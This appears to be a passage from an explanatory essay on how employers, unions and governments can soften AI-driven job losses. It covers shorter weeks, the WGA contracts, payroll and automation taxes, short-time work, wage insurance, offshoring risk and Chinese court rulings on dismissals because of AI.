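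Giving people the time itself is more expensive. If all 100 people worked a four-day week on full pay, the company would give up the whole saving of €1 million a year. Fewer people might leave, but even if nobody did, the company would save only €200,000 on replacements. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations shortened the working week for six months without cutting pay, and 56 chose to continue when it ended. Revenue held up and resignations fell by more than half. The employers had volunteered and presumably expected it to work, and the trial had no control group, so it shows that a shorter week is feasible for some companies but not how it would affect most. A company could also split the gain with its staff by shortening the working week by 10% and not replacing ten people who leave.

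### A say before the software arrives

Employees often know things about their work that a manager choosing software doesn't. Alibaba's best agents might have predicted that a tool that drew their attention away from other chats would cause trouble. Many European companies have a works council, a body of elected employees that management must inform and consult, and some also have employees on the board. The legal requirements vary by country.

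German companies with workers on their boards invested more than those without, Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found in 2021. Owners have traditionally feared that powerful employees would demand the profits from any new investment, which would make investing pointless. The researchers compared companies that a German reform had treated differently. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to keep giving a third of their board seats to workers, while smaller ones founded later did not. The companies with workers on the board also outsourced less work, but they didn't pay higher wages, and there was no clear effect on profits.

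In 1991, Finland gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that this slightly raised productivity and the companies' chances of survival, but improved job security only a little at most. Employers therefore have little reason to fear giving staff a voice, though it probably won't save many jobs. The study isn't about AI, which may threaten jobs more directly than the machines those representatives discussed.

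Unions can get firmer promises, as Hollywood's writers did in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99% of the votes cast by Writers Guild of America (WGA) members were for the contract. Under the contract, studios can't treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI. They must also tell writers if any material they give them came from AI. Writers can use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

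The next contract, which runs from May 2026 to May 2030, keeps those protections. According to the WGA, studios must now also give the union written notice if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment. The union can't veto the licence and isn't guaranteed a fee. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary "fairly light" on AI. WGA (2026) announced that members approved the contract with 90% of the vote, after negotiations in which rescuing their health fund was the top priority.

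The writers' contract covers all the major studios, so keeping their promise doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. A union that bargains with a single employer can't offer that assurance. The contract protects the terms on which writers work, but it doesn't oblige studios to commission any scripts, and the union says that the industry has shrunk and jobs have become scarcer.

### Monitoring staff and training their replacements

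AI tools at work can record almost everything their users do, and managers may want to use the records to judge people. A 2023 meta-analysis of 94 samples by Daniel Ravid and colleagues found no sign that electronic monitoring improved performance, and found that monitoring slightly increased stress. A sensible limit is to let individuals see their own data and managers see only group results, as Beane's system does. A company will still need some individual records to investigate fraud or serious complaints, and it can say in advance when it will open them.

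The same records can train AI to do the work. Alibaba's tool learned from earlier service chats, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant they studied spread the best agents' habits to other agents. Over time the best agents followed its suggestions more closely, which made their own work slightly worse. Future versions may therefore have fewer good human answers to learn from.

An employer could promise not to use people's work to train a system that replaces them, or to pay them if it does. A promise that covers only dismissal would barely constrain an employer that already planned to shrink by not replacing staff who leave. Without a broader promise, experts who suspect that recordings of their work will train their replacement have good reason to keep their best methods out of them. No trial has yet measured how much knowledge companies lose this way. The promise is also hard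 to police when the company buys its AI from a supplier, unless the contract forbids the supplier to train on the data.

### What survives a price war?

Strong competition changes which of these choices a company can keep up. Suppose that the team of 100 brings in €5.5 million a year from its existing work, which left a profit of €300,000 before AI. If competitors pass their savings on to customers, the company has to cut its prices and loses €1 million of that revenue. The third-year profits are then as follows:

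| | Prices hold | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Team of 80, by dismissal or departures** | €1.3m | €0.3m |
| **20 people in new work worth €60,000 each** | €1.5m | €0.5m |
| **20 people in new work worth €30,000 each** | €0.9m | −€0.1m |
| **Four-day week on full pay for all 100** | €0.3m | −€0.7m |

A team that shrinks through departures can survive the fall in prices if people leave quickly enough. If prices fell at once, it would lose €250,000 in the first year, but dismissing staff would lose more, at €300,000. Moving people into work that customers value is the best choice in both columns. Good tools, consultation and limits on monitoring cost little by comparison, and a profit share falls automatically when profit does.

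An employer needs spare profit to offer a shorter week on full pay, or to guarantee everyone a job whether or not there is work to do. It also needs spare profit to give long training to beginners who may leave, unless their work covers most of the cost. Generous notice and severance are one-off expenses, but a struggling company has to pay them when it is shortest of cash, so it helps to agree on them while business is good. Banks and software companies with large profits can afford most of these measures. A call-centre operator whose clients buy on price can afford the cheaper half, and could offer a shorter week only if its rivals had to offer one too.

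## Can one country's laws make it cheaper to hold back?

A call-centre operator that offers a shorter week on full pay may lose its clients to operators that don't. If the law required every operator to offer one, none would gain an advantage by refusing. A fine for Sunday opening has the same effect in the bakery example, and neither baker has to trust the other. A country can therefore secure some restraint without a treaty if its law covers every competitor in the market.

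But suppose a third bakery outside the town boundary delivers on Sundays and takes €400 from each of the two closed ones. They now earn €600 each, less than the €800 they made when both opened. Frontier labs are in this position, because an American speed limit would bind OpenAI and Anthropic but not their Chinese rivals. Many companies that adopt AI don't face this problem, because their competitors are in the same country and often in the same town.

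### Taxing people and machines

Tax law already affects an employer's choice between a person and a machine. In 2020 Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera estimated that American taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of what labour earned. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% for most of the 2010s and about 5% after the tax reform of 2017. In July 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of most equipment at once, which helps keep that rate low.

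Suppose a worker would do a job for $70 after tax, and a machine could do it for $90. If tax takes 30% of what the company pays for the worker and 5% of what it pays for the machine, the worker costs $100 and the machine about $95. The company buys the machine, even though the machine uses more of the economy's resources. Real taxes on equipment are more complicated. In the three economists' model, setting both taxes at their best levels would have raised American employment by about 4%.

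An employer that rents AI by the month gets less of this advantage than one that buys robots. It deducts the fee from its taxable profit, just as it deducts wages. The main difference in its own tax bill is that American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on most wages but not on software. The tax breaks for equipment go to whoever owns the data centre, so they help the employer only if they make AI cheaper to rent. Taxing equipment more heavily would also raise the price of machines that help people do their jobs, such as hospital scanners.

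Cutting the tax on labour would give companies no reason to move abroad. Between 2007 and 2009 Sweden roughly halved the payroll tax on young workers, from about 31% to about 15%. Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, while young workers' pay after tax did not rise. A similar cut might help the young Americans whom companies have stopped hiring for office work. But the American tax is already much lower, so there is less to cut, and the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

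An automation tax goes further, because it charges a company for the harm its automation does to others. Bill Gates suggested taxing robots in 2017, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large companies in October 2025. South Korea has probably come closest, but it only slightly reduced a tax break for automation equipment in 2017.

Some theory supports a temporary tax. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles calculated that a robot tax is worthwhile as long as people who can no longer change career are still working, and should fall to zero once they retire. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to related work by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, in which automation does too much harm when displaced workers can't borrow enough to live on while they look for new work. Both arguments concern the speed of change, and would apply even if AI eventually made everyone better off.

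### Notice and reporting

The federal WARN Act requires American employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York requires 90 days and covers employers with as few as 50 workers. The Swedish evidence suggests that longer notice helps people find better-paid jobs, and a law spares a considerate employer from bearing the cost of notice while its rivals avoid it. Neither law covers a company that dismisses a few people at a time or stops hiring.

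New York also asks employers on its notice form whether automation was a reason, and Bloomberg found no company that had said yes. The question puts almost no burden on employers, but they decide for themselves what counts as a reason.

A federal bill would require more. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. Large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled, because of AI. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

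The count of unfilled vacancies would be the most useful part, because the payroll records suggest that AI has so far reduced hiring more than it has caused dismissals. It would also be the hardest to trust, because managers seldom have a single reason for not replacing someone, and a company that expects bad publicity will give a reason other than AI. The test Challenger and Lightcast proposed would make evasion harder by requiring companies to name the tasks that AI had taken over. Even accurate reports would barely change what a company gains by cutting jobs. Their main use would be to help governments decide when to use stronger measures.

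### Paying companies to keep people

Under a short-time work scheme, a company cuts its employees' hours instead of dismissing some of them, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's scheme replaces 60% of lost take-home pay, or 67% for parents. If a team of 100 moved to a four-day week, each person would keep roughly 92% of their old take-home pay. The company would save about as much in wages as if it had dismissed 20 people.

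These schemes work well in a short crisis. Daniel Kopp and Michael Siegenthaler compared Swiss companies that got short-time work support around the 2009 recession with applicants that officials turned down. The support prevented dismissals rather than postponing them, and may have saved as much in unemployment benefits as it cost. In France, Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that the scheme saved jobs at companies whose sales had collapsed. Companies with milder troubles mostly used the money to keep people they would have kept anyway.

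The results are less encouraging when the lost work doesn't return. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme kept many more people in their jobs during the same recession. But the companies that used it were often unproductive, and supporting them through a lasting slump made it harder for more productive employers nearby to grow. The workers gained little long-term protection, because many lost their jobs when the support ended.

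A call centre whose routine questions now go to AI faces a lasting change, so paying it to wait would probably repeat the Italian experience. German law partly reflects this, since ordinary short-time pay covers only a temporary loss of work. Since April 2024 Germany has also offered a training allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*) for companies going through structural change. It replaces the same share of take-home pay as short-time pay does while people train for a different job with the same employer, which pays for the course. To qualify, a company must have at least a fifth of its workforce in need of retraining, or a tenth if it is smaller. This allowance suits the changes AI brings much better, provided the employer has a different job to offer.

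### What Amodei proposed in June

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that policy can slow job losses while society works out how people should live if AI can do most of their work. He wants governments to collect much better data on displacement and to offer incentives such as tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would add long-term income support, perhaps a universal basic income, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains.

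Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it. An American programme for people who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to a cap, for two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age cutoff. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the extra tax they paid covered the cost of the programme. Wage insurance doesn't penalise employers for automating, so it gives no company a reason to leave the country. Amodei would make up the whole difference, which would give people less reason to hold out for a better-paid job.

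Tax breaks for avoiding layoffs are more doubtful. Like short-time work, they would pay many companies for keeping workers they never planned to dismiss. A government could limit this by paying only companies whose work AI had clearly changed, but it would have to rely on the kind of self-reporting that has failed in New York.

Amodei says we should "readily accept" the inefficiency of such policies, because AI's productivity gains are likely to make up for it. He also has a commercial interest in the choice of policy. Subsidies for employers don't make AI more expensive, whereas an automation tax would reduce Anthropic's sales. The taxes he suggests for later could cost the company much more, though they depend on job losses that may not happen.

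### The case against slowing adoption

Critics of such rules think inefficiency matters more than Amodei allows. When Gates suggested a robot tax, the economist Lawrence Summers asked why anyone would single out robots. Word processors, mobile banking and airport check-in machines also let fewer people do more work, and even vaccines reduce the need for doctors. Summers thought governments should help people who lose out from progress and let progress continue. The losses from delaying AI could be large. For example, a tax that made a hospital wait two years for software that reads scans would protect some jobs but harm patients.

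Rules against dismissal can also encourage the automation they are meant to prevent. David Autor, William Kerr and Adriana Kugler studied American states whose courts had made it easier for workers to sue over unfair dismissal. Employers there hired and fired less, invested more in equipment per worker and became less productive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which found that companies under scrutiny over labour issues invest in AI automation rather than other information technology. An employer that expects trouble dismissing people may buy software instead of hiring. Strong protection for existing staff could therefore make it even harder for young people to get their first job.

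This objection is much weaker against payroll tax cuts and wage insurance, because neither makes hiring more expensive. It is also weaker when the technology saves little. Delaying AI that does a job 2% more cheaply than a person costs society very little, while the person who loses the job may lose 40% of their pay. But a general tax or dismissal rule would also delay the hospital's software.

### Would the work move abroad?

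If a law makes it more expensive to replace people with AI, a company might move the work to a country without such a law, or lose business to a competitor there. Investors and skilled engineers might follow. The workers would then lose their jobs anyway, and the country would lose the tax on the company's profits.

A national law works best where the work has to be done near the customer. A care home in Leeds can't look after its residents from Manila, and its competitors are under the same law. Restaurants, hospitals and building firms are in much the same position. Software companies, translation agencies and call centres sell work that can be done abroad, where the law doesn't apply. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2009 that people abroad could in principle do between 22% and 29% of American jobs. Programmers and data-entry clerks were among the most exposed. AI now does their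 kind of work well too, so the law is weakest for many of the people who most need it.

Evidence from minimum wages supports the distinction. Hungary nearly doubled its minimum wage between 2000 and 2002, and Péter Harasztosi and Attila Lindner followed the companies that had to pay it. After four years, only about one in ten affected workers had lost their jobs. Customers paid about three quarters of the extra cost through higher prices, and owners paid the rest. Employment fell more in industries that exported, because foreign customers could buy elsewhere.

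Environmental rules have moved some production, though less than companies often predict. Michael Greenstone found that American counties under the strictest air-pollution rules lost about 590,000 jobs over 15 years compared with other counties. Some of that work moved to other American counties, which a national rule would also have covered. New York faces the same risk if it acts alone, since a bank can move its back office to another state more easily than to another country. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no sign that multinationals had moved their emissions abroad to avoid the European Union's carbon price. But the price was low in the years they studied, and many factories got most of their permits free.

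Factories are also more expensive to move than offices that work through a browser, so the evidence may understate how quickly digital work would relocate.

A government can reduce this problem by regulating sales to its residents instead of workplaces within its borders. If bank customers had a legal right to speak to a person, the bank would need people to take calls whether its call centre was in Ohio or Manila. The rule would protect jobs, though not necessarily domestic ones. Amodei suggests that democracies should coordinate their employment policies, since a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others. Coordination would protect traded work better, but it would require an international agreement. Inspectors would need access to far fewer secrets than under an agreement between labs.

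### What the Chinese courts decided

Since December 2025, Chinese tribunals in at least three cities have publicised rulings that a company may not dismiss someone simply because AI has taken over the job. These rulings are relevant because opponents of worker-protection laws often say that a country with such laws will lose to China.

The rulings depend on one clause of China's Labour Contract Law. An employer may dismiss someone who has done nothing wrong if a "major change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on new terms. The employer must then give 30 days' notice or a month's pay, plus severance.

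The first case came from Beijing, where a technology company had closed its map-data department and switched to AI. The city's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that the arbitration panel defined a major change as something the company could neither foresee nor resist, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces it to relocate. The panel reasoned that adopting AI to keep up with competitors is a business decision, so the company was trying to pass an ordinary risk on to its employee. Two courts later agreed, according to the employment-law alliance L&E Global's *China* (2026).

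Zhou, a quality supervisor in Hangzhou, earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models until the models took over the task. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused, according to EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled for Zhou. In a published statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the court said that the company's reasons did not include "business downsizing or operational difficulties" and that it had not shown the contract was impossible to continue. The court also considered the 40% pay cut unreasonable. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) reports that officials designated the ruling as a model for future cases. Model cases guide other Chinese courts but don't strictly bind them.

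A company can still abolish a job if it handles the change properly. A Shanghai court upheld the 2017 dismissal of a data analyst after ordinary business software took over his work. His employer had repeatedly offered him a store-management post at the same rank and pay, with training, but he refused. Unlike the Beijing panel, the court accepted that the new software was a major change. L&E Global describes Shanghai's approach as slightly more lenient than that of other regions.

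The penalties are also modest. A Guangzhou company paid Wei, a graphic designer it had replaced, 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court ordered it to pay another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Chinese law sets severance at a month's pay for each year of service and doubles it for an unlawful dismissal. Wei had worked there for just over three years, so the total of 76,000 yuan was probably worth seven or eight months' pay. A company whose AI did his job cheaply would recover that in saved wages within a year. An unlawfully dismissed worker can instead ask for the job back, which is a stronger deterrent.

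Enforcement is weak as well. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told the American radio network NPR that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its own laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. Still, most American employers can lawfully dismiss someone because of AI at any time, without severance. On paper, a Chinese company pays more to replace a person than its American rival does, so competition with China is a poor reason for keeping American protection so low. Competition remains a better reason to worry about limits on how fast AI labs can move, which these rulings don't address.

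Beijing has since gone a little further. On 23 October 2026 the government published guidelines from the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet. Under the full text, in ifeng's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), officials are to put AI first into dangerous and hard-to-fill jobs. They should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of its use in labour-intensive industries. When they review AI projects that need market-access approval and could eliminate many jobs, they must also assess the risk to employment. Companies are only "encouraged" to try a buffer period, in which they would warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs.

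Chinese researchers disagree about how much to restrain companies. In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia of the National Information Center, a government research body, suggests regulating job displacement that brings no matching benefit to society. This is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's complaint about so-so automation. The Beijing Daily commentary *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026) argues that easing displacement means preparing workers sooner, not slowing the use of AI.

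China is not holding back from AI in general. More than 30% of its larger manufacturers had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The courts in Hangzhou and Guangzhou publicised their cases only in 2026, so that figure can't show whether the publicity has slowed adoption. If officials restrain the use of AI in labour-intensive industries, foreign companies in those industries will face less competitive pressure from China to cut jobs.
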